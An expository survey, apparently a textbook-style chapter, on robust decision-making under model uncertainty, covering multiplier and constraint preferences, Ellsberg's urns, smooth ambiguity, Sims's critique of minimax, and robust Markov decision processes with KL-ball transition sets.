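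In one version of the game, both players commit to complete plans at the start, while in another they choose afresh at every moment. The outcomes are the same under a Bellman–Isaacs condition, which requires the value at each moment to be the same whichever player moves first.

The condition can fail if the agent's options are all-or-nothing. Let a multiplier agent with λ = 0.5 choose between the running gamble and a sure 0.4. If the agent moves first, it takes the sure payoff and gets 0.4. If nature moves first, its best choice is to lower the chance of winning to 0.4, and the agent gets 0.410 including the penalty. If the agent can divide its stake, it puts 20 percent into the gamble and the rest into the sure payoff, and secures 0.410 in either order.

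When the order does not matter, the cautious plan is also optimal for an ordinary agent who fully believes the worst-case model. In the example, someone who puts the chance of winning at 0.4 has no reason to change the 20 percent share. Hansen and colleagues call this a Bayesian interpretation of the robust rule. The claim is weaker than it sounds because the belief depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence. Doubling the stakes would change the worst-case model for a given share, even without new data.

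The order of moves also matters for the link between the two preferences. Every solution of the constraint problem has a matching λ, but to find a matching η for a given λ, Hansen and colleagues have to assume that the order can be exchanged. The matching η is then the discounted relative entropy of the worst-case model.

### Continuation entropy

With a fixed λ, the penalty per nat of distortion is the same at every date, so the agent doesn't need to track past distortion. A fixed η limits total distortion, so the agent must track how much remains. The earlier constraint agent, with η = 0.06, refuses a single even bet to lose $100 or gain $200 but accepts a hundred of them as a package. If it applies the full η to the last toss after 99 have been settled, the worst expected payoff is −$1.44, and it refuses a bet that it had planned to take. Resetting the limit in effect lets nature reuse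 the distortion that it had already applied to the settled tosses.

Hansen and colleagues prevent this by adding a state variable, continuation entropy, which is the amount of distortion nature has left. At each step it must satisfy

r = (relative entropy of the next step) + exp(−δ) × E_p[r′],

where δ is the discount rate and r′ is the amount left after the step. Nature decides before the outcome is known how much to reserve for each state that could follow, and the average uses nature's distorted probabilities.

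In the hundred bets (without discounting), nature's best plan uses 0.0006 nats on each toss. Before the last toss, r is therefore 0.0006 and the worst expected payoff is about $44.80, so the agent accepts the bet as planned.

Nature divides its budget so that one more nat would do the same harm, λ, in every state. Along the solution, r is therefore a function of the ordinary state of the system, so an economist who knows λ can ignore r. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues recommend computing with the penalty version. They use the constraint version mainly to examine whether the agent's plans are consistent.

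### Are constraint preferences dynamically consistent?

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider argued that they are not. As Hansen and colleagues report the argument, a set of models supports consistent plans without an extra state variable if it is rectangular, meaning that nature can combine any permitted distortion at one date and history with any permitted distortion at another. A KL ball over whole paths isn't rectangular, because distorting one toss leaves less of the allowed divergence for the rest. Epstein and Schneider propose enlarging such a set just enough to make it rectangular.

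Hansen and colleagues reply that making a relative-entropy ball rectangular enlarges it immensely. Distorting the probabilities after a particular history adds to relative entropy only in proportion to the probability of that history. In the hundred bets, each sequence of four tosses has a probability of 1/16. Making the fifth toss a certain loss after one such sequence adds (log 2)/16, or 0.043 nats, which is within the budget of 0.06. The ball contains a model like this for each of the 16 sequences, so the rectangular set must contain their combination, in which the fifth toss is always a loss. The same construction works for every later toss, so the agent has to value the hundred bets at less than −$9,600, although it valued one bet alone at −$1.44.

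They also describe a smaller rectangular set, built by solving the penalty game and recording how much nature distorts at each date and in each event. Nature may then distort up to that amount. If the order of moves does not matter, this set gives the same decisions as the original problem and satisfies Epstein and Schneider's requirement. But the agent needs the solution before it can state its beliefs, and must then commit to them. Hansen and colleagues reply that every theory under discussion involves some commitment, including Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain why an agent commits to its prior.

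The reply shows that a constraint agent can carry out its plans, but it doesn't resolve a difficulty that continuation entropy creates. The agent accepts the last of a hundred bets and would refuse the same bet offered alone, even though only one toss remains in both cases. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A multiplier agent doesn't have this problem. With λ at about $4,330 per nat, the value that matches the hundred-bet budget, it accepts the bet in both cases.

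### A consumer who distrusts an income forecast

Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini applied the theory to saving in 1999. In the simpler of QuantEcon's two versions, a consumer receives an uncertain income and earns a gross return R on savings. The consumer minimizes the discounted sum of squared shortfalls of consumption from a high target, with discount factor γ.

If γR = 1 and the consumer trusts the model, the expected shortfall next quarter equals today's. This is the permanent-income model, in which consumption responds only to news about lifetime resources. With a quadratic objective, income volatility does not affect the plan, so the consumer does no precautionary saving (extra saving because income is uncertain).

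A consumer with multiplier preferences saves as a precaution. Hansen and Sargent show that the decision still separates into two steps. The consumer first works out, as before, how much to consume for any known sequence of incomes, then plugs in forecasts from the worst-case model instead of the baseline. These forecasts make the consumer feel poorer. If the baseline is correct, income turns out better than the consumer feared, and the shortfall shrinks over time.

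QuantEcon uses numbers from post-war US data, with a γ of 0.9971 per quarter. Its formulas imply that the distrustful consumer starts with a shortfall 84 percent larger than that of a trusting consumer with the same wealth and income. Under the baseline, this shortfall shrinks by an average of 0.24 percent a quarter and takes about 250 quarters to reach the trusting consumer's level.

A trusting but more patient consumer, with γ raised to 0.99953 and the annual discount rate thus lowered from about 1.2 to 0.2 percent, would consume and save exactly the same amounts in every quarter. An economist therefore cannot tell distrust from patience using only data on consumption and saving.

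Impatience can also cancel distrust. An impatient consumer wants to consume more now and let the shortfall grow later, by a factor of 1/(γR) each quarter. Take a plan that keeps the expected shortfall constant under the baseline. Under the worst-case model, the same plan has a growing shortfall, and for the right γ it grows at just the rate the impatient consumer wants. The consumer therefore adopts the plan of someone patient and trusting. In QuantEcon's lecture on pricing, the formulas allow this match only down to a γ of 0.9942, the square of 0.9971. (The lecture's verbal summary gives the lower discount factor to the trusting consumer, but its proposition correctly gives it to the distrustful one.)

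Prices of risky assets can separate the two explanations, but a riskless bond has the same price for both consumers because the return on savings fixes it. Suppose the worst-case model lowers the mean of the next income shock by 0.1 standard deviations, and a claim pays $1 if the shock is negative. The patient consumer puts the chance of payment at 50 percent, while the distrustful one prices the claim as if the chance were 54 percent. Each also adjusts for how much an extra dollar would be worth.

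The distrustful consumer therefore demands a larger premium on assets that lose value when income disappoints. Economists summarize such premiums by the market price of risk, the highest expected excess return available per unit of standard deviation. QuantEcon shows that a worst-case shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises it by about 0.1. This shift would be hard to detect because even after 100 quarters it equals only one standard error of the average shock, so a modest doubt can account for a large premium. These prices count against patience as the explanation, but they do not establish distrust, because a consumer who trusted the model and had an extra, risk-sensitive aversion to known risks would produce the same prices.

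### Several models, none of them trusted

A policymaker choosing a climate policy usually has several models to consult instead of a single baseline. Hansen and Marinacci separate three kinds of uncertainty: risk, which remains when the right model is known; ambiguity about which of several models is right; and misspecification, which means that possibly none of them is right. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) treats ambiguity and misspecification separately for agents who decide over time. Such an agent can doubt both its prior (the probabilities it gives to the models) and each model's likelihood (the probabilities the model gives to events).

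The running gamble shows how the two doubts combine. Let the agent have two models of the coin, one with a 0.4 chance of winning and one with 0.6, and a prior that gives them even odds:

| | Trusts the prior | Distrusts the prior, λ = 0.5 | Assumes the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts each model | 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.4 |
| Distrusts each model, λ = 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.212 |

When both doubts have the same λ, together they are equivalent to doubt about a single fair coin, and the value is 0.283, as before. Doubt about the models can lower the value below 0.4, which doubt about the prior alone cannot do.

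Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a foundation for the value in the lower right corner. They call the agent's own models "structured", meaning that the agent has scientific or other substantive reasons for them. All other distributions are "unstructured", and serve only to test how a decision would fare if the structured models were wrong. If Q is the set of structured models, the agent values an act at

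min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + λ min over q in Q of KL(p‖q)}.

The penalty on a model p thus depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. Swapping the two minimizations shows that the criterion equals the lowest of the multiplier values for the models in Q. As λ grows without limit, the criterion becomes max-min expected utility over Q alone, which is the criterion of an agent who does not fear misspecification. The general theory replaces λ KL(p‖q) with a wider class of statistical distances.

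Their axioms concern two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons that the agent could defend by argument, so it may leave some pairs of acts unranked. In the relative-entropy case, one act ranks above another if its multiplier value is at least as high for every structured model. The second ranking governs choice and must cover every pair. It agrees with the first wherever the first ranks a pair. An axiom they call caution requires it to place a sure payoff above an uncertain act when the first leaves the two unranked.

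With λ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.212 under the first coin model and 0.366 under the second. Both values exceed 0.2, so the agent prefers the gamble to a sure 0.2. A sure 0.3 is better than the gamble under the first model but worse under the second, so the agent takes the sure payoff by the caution axiom. An agent that drops this axiom can combine the two values in other ways. If it averages them, weighted by its prior, the gamble is worth 0.289, which is still less than the sure 0.3.

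The theory takes Q as given and provides no method for choosing it. The choice matters because another axiom makes the agent indifferent between acts that differ only on events to which every structured model gives zero probability. Adding structured models therefore helps with a forgotten accident only if at least one of them gives it positive probability. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have the agent commit to a complete plan at the start, expressly to avoid questions of dynamic consistency, so their axioms do not settle the dispute with Epstein and Schneider.

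*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis by Formenti (2026), applies the version without caution to games. Players repeatedly meet new opponents, see only part of what happened, and choose actions that are best given conjectures consistent with their observations. In the standard theory, every Nash equilibrium fits this description, but when players fear misspecification, equilibria in which they randomize may not. Suppose one action pays 0 or 1 depending on an opponent's coin toss, and another pays 0.5 for certain. A player who trusts the even odds is indifferent and so willing to randomize. A player with λ = 0.5 values the first action at 0.283 and always takes the second, even after observing thousands of tosses.

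Earlier work on ambiguity aversion found that more averse players have more self-confirming equilibria, provided that they observe their own payoffs. Aversion discourages them from trying unfamiliar actions, while experience removes the ambiguity about familiar ones. Formenti finds that this pattern does not hold in general when players fear misspecification. It does hold if they observe their payoffs and nature cannot distort anything that their observations have confirmed.

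## Can choices separate risk aversion from distrust of a model?

If we can't use saving or asset prices to distinguish a consumer who distrusts a model from one with an extra aversion to known risks, distrust and adversaries may seem to add nothing to the theory. The argument is that the formulas for exponential utility and the penalized worst case are identical, so agents who use either one rank all acts identically. An agent that "distrusts its model" would then be only a risk-averse agent under another description.

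The formulas are provably identical, but the claim about rankings is less certain, because two agents can use the same formula and still choose differently if they apply it to different quantities.

### One source of uncertainty

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that choices cannot separate risk aversion from distrust of a model when all uncertainty comes from one source and an act gives a sure payoff in each state. A multiplier agent with utility u then ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility agent with utility −exp(−u/λ) would, so its choices reveal only this combined function. In an example from a 2008 draft of the paper, an agent that trusts its baseline and has utility −exp(−x) always makes the same choices as a risk-neutral multiplier agent with λ = 1.

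An agent can also combine risk aversion with distrust of the model. An agent with the utility −½ log(1 + exp(−2x)) and λ = 0.5 has the combined function −1 − exp(−2x), so it ranks these acts just like the exponential-utility agent at κ = 2. The only restriction on the combined function is that it must have an upper limit. The logarithm has none, so an expected-utility agent whose utility is the logarithm of its payoff can't be redescribed as a multiplier agent with a finite λ.

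According to the draft, different descriptions of the same choices can also lead to different judgements about welfare. If an inspector certified that the odds of the gamble in the running example were even, its value to the risk-neutral agent with λ = 0.5 would rise from 0.283 to 0.5. The certificate would be worthless to the exponential-utility agent with κ = 2. An economist who had seen only their choices between uncertified gambles could not tell which agent would pay for the inspection.

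### Ellsberg's two boxes

Daniel Ellsberg's best-known examples add a second source of uncertainty. One box holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person chooses a box and a colour, and wins 1 if a ball drawn from that box has that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the box with known proportions.

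These choices are inconsistent with expected utility. Someone who prefers the known box when betting on red must think the chance of red in the unknown box is below one half. If they also prefer the known box when betting on black, they must think the chance of black is below one half too, but the two chances have to sum to 1.

The known box gives the economist a reference point, provided that the agent believes what it is told about the contents. The exponential-utility agent applies its curved utility to the final payoff, whichever box the ball comes from. The distrustful agent calculates ordinary expected utility for the known box, and lets nature distort only the draw from the unknown one. Three agents that were indistinguishable with one source now differ:

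| Agent | Bet on known box | Bet on unknown box | Known chance that is as good as the unknown bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, κ = 2, no distrust | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.5 |
| Risk-neutral, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Utility −½ log(1 + exp(−2x)), λ = 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.283 | 0.430 |

In this version, nature distorts the probabilities of the two colours directly. If nature instead distorts a uniform belief about the unknown box's contents, with β = −2, a bet on either colour from that box is worth 0.419, the same as a bet on the unknown coin. A bet on the known box is still worth 0.5. Both versions produce Ellsberg's pattern.

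The premise about rankings is therefore false once some acts have odds that the agent accepts. But the original argument is still partly right, because the choices in the table also fit an agent that gives each colour an even chance in both boxes, never imagines an adversary, and dislikes variation in expected utility more when it comes from the unknown box. Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences always have this second description. We can therefore use choices to separate an agent's attitude to known odds from its attitude to unknown ones, but not to establish that it imagines an adversary.

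Strzalecki proves a similar result without objective odds, using two subjective sources of uncertainty, such as two stock markets. The agent's choices then show how much more it dislikes uncertainty from one source than from the other. If it distrusted both equally, its choices would look like those of an ordinary risk-averse agent.

### Which axiom singles out relative entropy

Strzalecki found that Savage's sure-thing principle singles out relative entropy from the penalties that variational preferences allow. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had doubted that any meaningful axiom about behaviour would do this. The principle is that if two acts give the same result outside some event, their ranking does not depend on that result. If at least three separate events matter to the agent, a variational preference (with a technical continuity condition) satisfies the principle exactly when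 it is a multiplier preference, with expected utility as the limit of infinite λ.

The sure-thing principle does not involve relative entropy, but in the proof it implies that the agent ranks acts by the average, over states, of some function φ of the utility in each state. Under variational preferences, adding the same amount of utility in every state also leaves rankings unchanged. As with exponential utility for money, only a linear or exponential φ has this property, and the Gibbs variational principle then turns the exponential into a relative-entropy penalty. Preferences with a penalty based on any other statistical distance therefore violate the sure-thing principle in some choices.

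The principle also distinguishes multiplier from constraint preferences. Suppose three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. One act pays 0.4 in both A and B, and another pays 0 in A and 1 in B. They pay the same amount in C. An agent with a KL ball of radius 0.097 reacts to that common amount:

| Common payoff in C | 0.4 in A and B | 0 in A, 1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.291 |
| −10 | −5.30 | −5.26 |

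When C is harmless, nature distorts the odds between A and B, and the agent prefers the steady payoff. When C is a disaster, nature uses nearly all of its budget to make C more likely, and the agent prefers the riskier act. A multiplier agent with λ = 0.5 prefers the steady payoff in both cases, because the payoff in C adds the same term to both sides of the comparison.

### Measuring λ

Strzalecki proposes measuring λ from two sure amounts, one that the person values the same as a bet on the known box and one for the unknown box. The first gives the curvature of utility, and the difference between them then gives λ. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, simplify this by asking which known chance of the prize is as good as the unknown bet. Expected utility is linear in a known chance, so they don't need to measure the curvature. If winning has a utility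 of 1 and losing 0, the answer r satisfies

exp(−r/λ) = [1 + exp(−1/λ)]/2.

They used the method in surveys of more than 5,000 people, with a prize of 15 euros or dollars. The median answer was 40.6 percent in the Netherlands and 47.0 percent in the United States. With utility scaled from 0 to 1, these medians correspond to κ of about 0.77 and 0.24, both well below the value of 2 in the running example.

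About 23 percent of the Dutch and 36 percent of the American respondents preferred the unknown box even to a known chance of one half. Baillon and colleagues include these respondents by dropping the axiom of uncertainty aversion and letting the parameter change sign, so that nature maximizes instead of minimizing. The result is the free-energy formula with a positive β at nature's node.

The estimates show how much attitudes vary, but they do not test the theory. Each respondent's single answer determines a single parameter, so the formula fits every respondent perfectly. A test would need bets at different stakes. If the prize's utility doubles, a multiplier agent with λ = 0.5 lowers its matching chance from 0.283 to 0.169, while a constraint agent does not change its answer. Some of the data are also weak, because more than half of the Dutch respondents had no money at stake, and about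 16 percent gave answers close to 0 or 1, which are hard to interpret as considered attitudes.

### Three colours in one box

Ellsberg's other example uses a single box with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay the prize. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

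If the state is the colour of the ball, and so the only source of uncertainty, a multiplier agent can't make the common choices at any λ. It prefers red to black only if its baseline gives red the higher probability, and it prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if its baseline gives black the higher probability. With equal baseline probabilities and λ = 0.5, it values both single-colour bets at 0.170 and both two-colour bets at 0.430. Replacing the penalty with a KL ball around the same baseline doesn't produce the common choices either, because the KL ball is also symmetric in red and black.

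The pattern appears when nature distorts the belief about the contents instead. Let the proportion of black balls be anything from 0 to 2/3, with all values equally likely, and let β be −2:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0.297 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 0.630 |

The agent now prefers the bet with the known chance in each pair. It still satisfies the sure-thing principle for acts that depend on the contents of the box, but violates it for acts that depend on the colour drawn. So whether a model can explain these choices depends on what the modeller counts as a state.

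### The smooth ambiguity model

Distorting a belief about the contents is a special case of a model due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Their agent has a belief μ over possible probability models π, and ranks acts by

E_μ[φ(E_π[u])].

The function u represents the agent's attitude to risk, φ its attitude to ambiguity, and μ the ambiguity it perceives. A linear φ gives ordinary expected utility, because the agent then averages over the models. An exponential φ gives what Klibanoff and colleagues call constant ambiguity aversion, the case that matches a relative-entropy penalty on the belief.

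Separating μ from φ addresses a weakness of max-min expected utility. An agent that uses a larger set of models than another may have less information or be more averse to ambiguity, and the set alone doesn't show which. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that their own parameter has the same limitation.

A single bet on the unknown box cannot separate belief from attitude in the smooth model either. An agent with κ = 2 that considers every proportion of red equally likely values the bet at 0.419, as does an agent with κ = 2.78 that is sure the box holds either 25 or 75 red balls. The two agents would value a bet on the box's contents differently. A ticket that pays 1 if more than 80 percent of the balls are red is worth 0.095 to the first agent and nothing to the second.

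Klibanoff and colleagues use such bets in their axioms. This works when someone can open a box to settle the bet, but nobody can directly check which climate model is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts and show that these preferences uniquely determine its parameters. They focus particularly on the case where the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities.

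### Sims's objection

The economist Christopher Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, accepts that such models may describe how people behave but objects to using them as advice. He sees no reason for a central bank to violate the sure-thing principle deliberately, and he expects that most people would change their choices if they saw the consequences. Klibanoff and colleagues, however, expect many people to stand by the three-colour choices after reflection. Neither paper tests its prediction.

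One consequence Sims has in mind is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent holds a ticket on each of the unknown box's two colours, which together always pay 1. If it values each ticket on its own at 0.419, it will sell them for 0.45 each and end up with 0.90. An agent that considers its whole position refuses the first sale, because 0.45 in cash plus a ticket worth 0.419 is less than the 1 it already has. A risk-averse expected-utility agent could lose money in the same way if it valued its tickets one at a time, so the example is a stronger argument against valuing tickets that way than against minimax reasoning.

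Sims also argues that the worst-case model can amount to a belief that nobody would defend. He recommends working out which prior would justify a minimax decision and discarding the result if the prior makes no sense. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this kind of check with four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. The minimax policy reduced expected performance only moderately, but the priors that would justify it put heavy weight on one of the four models.

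The usual reply is that the agent uses the worst-case model to choose but doesn't believe it. QuantEcon notes that worst-case probabilities depend on the plan, so the agent in the two-box example evaluates a bet on red as if red had a 34.3 percent chance, and a bet on black as if red had a 65.7 percent chance. The agent could not consistently believe both probabilities, but it can use each in a separate calculation while its belief about the contents stays uniform.

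The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but anyone who makes it can no longer defend a cautious decision as optimal for someone who believed the worst-case model. The decision has to be reasonable in itself. At β = −30, an agent prefers a sure 0.47 to the earlier gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 0 instead of 1, and calling the calculation a device doesn't make that choice any better. So even someone who accepts the reply can use Sims's check on the implied probabilities to detect when λ is too small.

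Sims also criticizes the choice of errors that the method considers. The applications to monetary policy that he reviews guard against errors in the coefficients of a linear model. They assume that inflation has no beneficial long-run effect on output, and they omit the risk of a deflationary spiral in which the central bank loses control of prices. Sims considers both issues much more important than the coefficients.

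An example adapted from Sims's paper shows how a model's form can hide the larger effect of uncertainty. A policymaker wants *ax* to be close to a target of 10, where *x* is the policy and *a* is an uncertain multiplier with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best policy is 8, because a larger *x* also magnifies the error in *a*. If the modeller writes everything as deviations from a steady state of 10, uncertainty about *a* affects only the response to changes in the target. When the target rises to 11, the model gives a policy of 10.8, although the best policy is 8.8. Sims concludes that minimax calculations are welcome as an aid to assessing uncertainty but cannot replace that assessment.

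## Markov decision processes with a KL ball around each transition

Sims objected that minimax methods often guard against the wrong errors. In a Markov decision process, errors in the transition probabilities are obvious ones to guard against, because planners usually estimate these probabilities from limited records and the best policy can depend heavily on them. Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, plan for the worst case when all of these probabilities can vary within limits.

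Each state s and action a has a baseline distribution q(·|s,a) over next states. The actual distribution may be any p in the KL ball of radius η around it. A policy's value is its lowest expected discounted reward over all models built from such distributions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value. This problem is a distributionally robust Markov decision process.

### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

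Nature's choice for one state and action does not limit its choice for any other, or its choice when the process returns to the same state and action. This independence is (s,a)-rectangularity, a version of the property that Epstein and Schneider wanted sets of models to have. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the report behind the 2005 article, proves that it leads to a robust Bellman equation:

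V(s) = max over a of {r(s,a) + γ min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′)},

where p ranges over the ball around q(·|s,a). To see why, suppose the agent has chosen an action. Nature must pick p for this step and models for all later steps. Since p does not restrict the later choices, nature can make the value of every possible next state as low as it can go, and then choose p to favour the worst of them. If a distortion now used up some of nature's later freedom, the lowest value of s′ would depend on what nature had already done, and a single number V(s′) could not represent it.

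Rectangularity also simplifies the agent's policy, which can be deterministic and depend only on the current state. Weaker assumptions about nature can require more complicated policies. Suppose an agent has ten turns and presses one of two buttons on each. It knows that one button pays 1 and the other pays nothing, but not which is which.

| What nature may choose | Agent's best policy | Guaranteed expected total |
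|---|---|---|
| Each button's payoff separately, at every press | Any | 0 |
| Which one button pays, at every press | Press at random | 5 |
| Which one button pays, once at the start | Press at random, then stay with the button that pays | 9.5 |

The first row is the (s,a)-rectangular case, in which nature makes both buttons worthless even though the agent knows that one of them gives a reward. The second row is the s-rectangular case, in which nature chooses for all the actions in a state together, before it sees which one the agent takes. The agent must randomize here, because nature could defeat any predictable press. In the third row, the agent must remember what it has seen.

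*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) cites earlier work showing that finding the best policy is NP-hard without any form of rectangularity. Computer scientists therefore do not expect to find a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the agent does equally well whether it or nature commits first. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they state this for any set of transition matrices. But the recursion is exact only if nature can choose each state's probabilities separately, and Iyengar criticizes them for overlooking this assumption.

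Iyengar also gives an example where rectangularity conflicts with what the agent knows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions. A rectangular nature, however, can use one urn for the first announcement and a different urn for the second. If the first urn has no green balls and the second has no blue ones, the ball is certainly red. If the first has no blue balls and the second has no green ones, the chance of red is only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. An agent that plans for a rectangular nature therefore values a bet that pays 1 on red at 1/9.

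### The robust backup

The one-dimensional formula for the worst expected payoff over a KL ball replaces nature's search over distributions with a search over λ. Substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max over a of {r(s,a) + γ max over λ ≥ 0 of [−λ log Σ q(s′|s,a) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λη]}.

At λ = 0, the bracket stands for the lowest V(s′) among the possible next states. The best λ is never larger than the gap between the highest and lowest V(s′) divided by η, because beyond that point the term −λη pushes the bracket below the lowest V(s′). The bracket is also concave in λ, so the planner can find the maximum by bisection, which halves the search interval at each step. Robust value iteration then runs as follows:

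1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state and action, find the best λ by bisection and calculate the expression in braces.
3. Replace each V(s) with the largest result for that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than (1 − γ)ε/(2γ), where ε is the error that the planner will accept.
5. In each state, choose the action with the largest result.

As in ordinary value iteration, each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the extra computation as practically nothing, since bisection adds only a logarithmic factor. In Iyengar's timings for a related set of models, however, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, although the number of passes was the same.

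Iyengar also tested robust policies on randomly generated optimal stopping problems. Policies designed for 95 percent confidence sets earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but their worst-case performance was more than 2.5 times as good. Iyengar measured the worst case over the same sets used to design the policies, so the result does not show how they would perform under other kinds of error.

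### A machine that may fail at any step

Suppose a machine survives each step with probability 0.95 and earns 1 for every step that it begins in working order, with no discounting. Its expected life is 1/0.05 = 20 steps, and it survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Lowering the survival probability to 0.90 produces a relative entropy of

0.9 log(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = 0.0207 nats.

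With a ball of this radius, nature chooses a survival probability of 0.90 at every step. Expected life falls to 10 steps, and the chance of surviving that long falls to 0.35. The backup gives the same expected life. If a working machine is worth 10, the bracket is largest at λ = 13.4, where it equals 9.28 − 0.28 = 9, and adding the reward of 1 gives 10.

Whether 0.35 is too pessimistic depends on where the error comes from. Iyengar sets the radius from data. With n recorded transitions from a state and action, n times the relative entropy between the true distribution and the estimate is distributed approximately as half a χ² variable with one fewer degree of freedom than there are next states. For a machine that either survives or fails, 93 records give a 95 percent confidence region with a radius of 0.0207. If the same unknown probability applies at every step, a single estimation error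 affects all ten steps, and a cautious engineer should allow for a true value of 0.90. Iyengar proves that if the agent's policy is the same at every step, the worst case is equally bad whether the transition probabilities must stay fixed or can change between steps.

Now suppose the ten steps are different stages of a process, and the engineer has 93 records for each. For all ten balls to contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence, each needs a radius of about 0.042, and the guaranteed chance of surviving all ten stages is only 0.26. A joint confidence region that limits the sum of the ten relative entropies to 0.098 has the same confidence level and guarantees a chance of 0.42. The rectangular set formed by the ten separate balls gives a much lower guarantee because it includes models in which every estimate is badly wrong in the same direction.

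The renewed budget is also hard to justify if the designer believes that total disruption over the path is limited. With a single budget of 0.0207 nats for all ten steps, nature can lower the chance of survival only to 0.50. If the single budget covers the machine's whole life, expected life falls to 16.3 steps, compared with 10 under the renewed budget.

### Remedies for overcaution

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds a confidence region for the unknown parameters from an observed history, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over that region. As the ten stages show, a joint region can avoid much of the overcaution, but it lacks the independence that makes the Bellman equation exact.

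Another remedy, used by Mannor, Mebel and Xu in a 2012 paper on coupled uncertainty, is to limit how often nature can act. If nature can lower the machine's survival probability to 0.90 in at most three of the ten steps, the machine survives with probability 0.51. The planner can still use dynamic programming if the state includes how many more times nature can act.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It shows that CVaR is also the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget, where the errors can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Suppose α = 1/2 and the agent tosses a fair coin twice, winning 0 or 1 each time. If the limit applies to each toss separately, the worst errors make the agent certain to win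 0 on both tosses, for a total of 0. If the limit applies once to the whole sequence, the probability of winning 0 twice can rise only from 1/4 to 1/2, and the worst expected total is 0.5.

Soft-robust methods apply a risk measure to a probability distribution over plausible models instead of planning for the worst case, much as a planner with a negative β on its belief does. *RASR* (2022) points out that existing soft-robust methods are averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral towards the randomness within each model. The designer must also supply the distribution over models, which Nilim and El Ghaoui consider difficult in practice.

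### Where a fixed ball and a fixed penalty differ

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, shows that minimizing the expected exponential of total cost over a finite horizon is equivalent to minimizing the worst expected cost when nature incurs a penalty of λ per nat at every transition. This is the penalized recursion behind Howard and Matheson's method. (Osogami writes γ for the risk-aversion parameter κ and prints the penalty weight as γ, but the paper's own definition of the criterion gives 1/γ.) The result extends to random costs with uncertain distributions. Nature then also incurs a penalty for distorting each cost's distribution, and the matching criterion replaces each random cost with its certainty equivalent before adding the costs.

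Fixed sets of models correspond to different risk measures. Osogami shows that if each transition probability can be multiplied by at most 1/α, the robust process is equivalent to applying CVaR at every step. The theorem also covers sets that correspond to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. The same backward argument works for KL balls, although the theorem does not cover them. The worst expected payoff over a KL ball is the entropic value at risk, so a robust process with KL balls applies that measure at every step.

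A ball therefore behaves like a penalty whose λ varies with the state and action. Each λ is set so that nature uses the full radius, unless a smaller radius is enough to make the worst next state certain.

To compare a ball with a fixed penalty, suppose the machine earns 1 only if it survives all ten steps. With the ball, nature lowers the survival probability to 0.90 at every step. A penalty of λ = 1.34 also gives 0.90 at the last step, where survival earns the full reward. At the first step, nature lowers the probability only to 0.927 under the penalty, because surviving that step is worth much less than 1 when nine steps remain. The initial value is 0.35 with the ball and 0.51 with the penalty. As with the earlier gambles, doubling the reward changes nature's choice only under the fixed penalty, where the survival probability at the last step falls to 0.81.

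If the set of models is fixed, it makes no difference whether the agent discounts before or after taking the worst case, as in Strzalecki's result on the timing of news. The total and nested criteria therefore give the same values and policies under a rectangular set of balls, although they differ under a fixed penalty.

### How much data a KL ball requires

The robust backup uses the baseline probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Theorists usually assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, and ask how many samples guarantee a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible.

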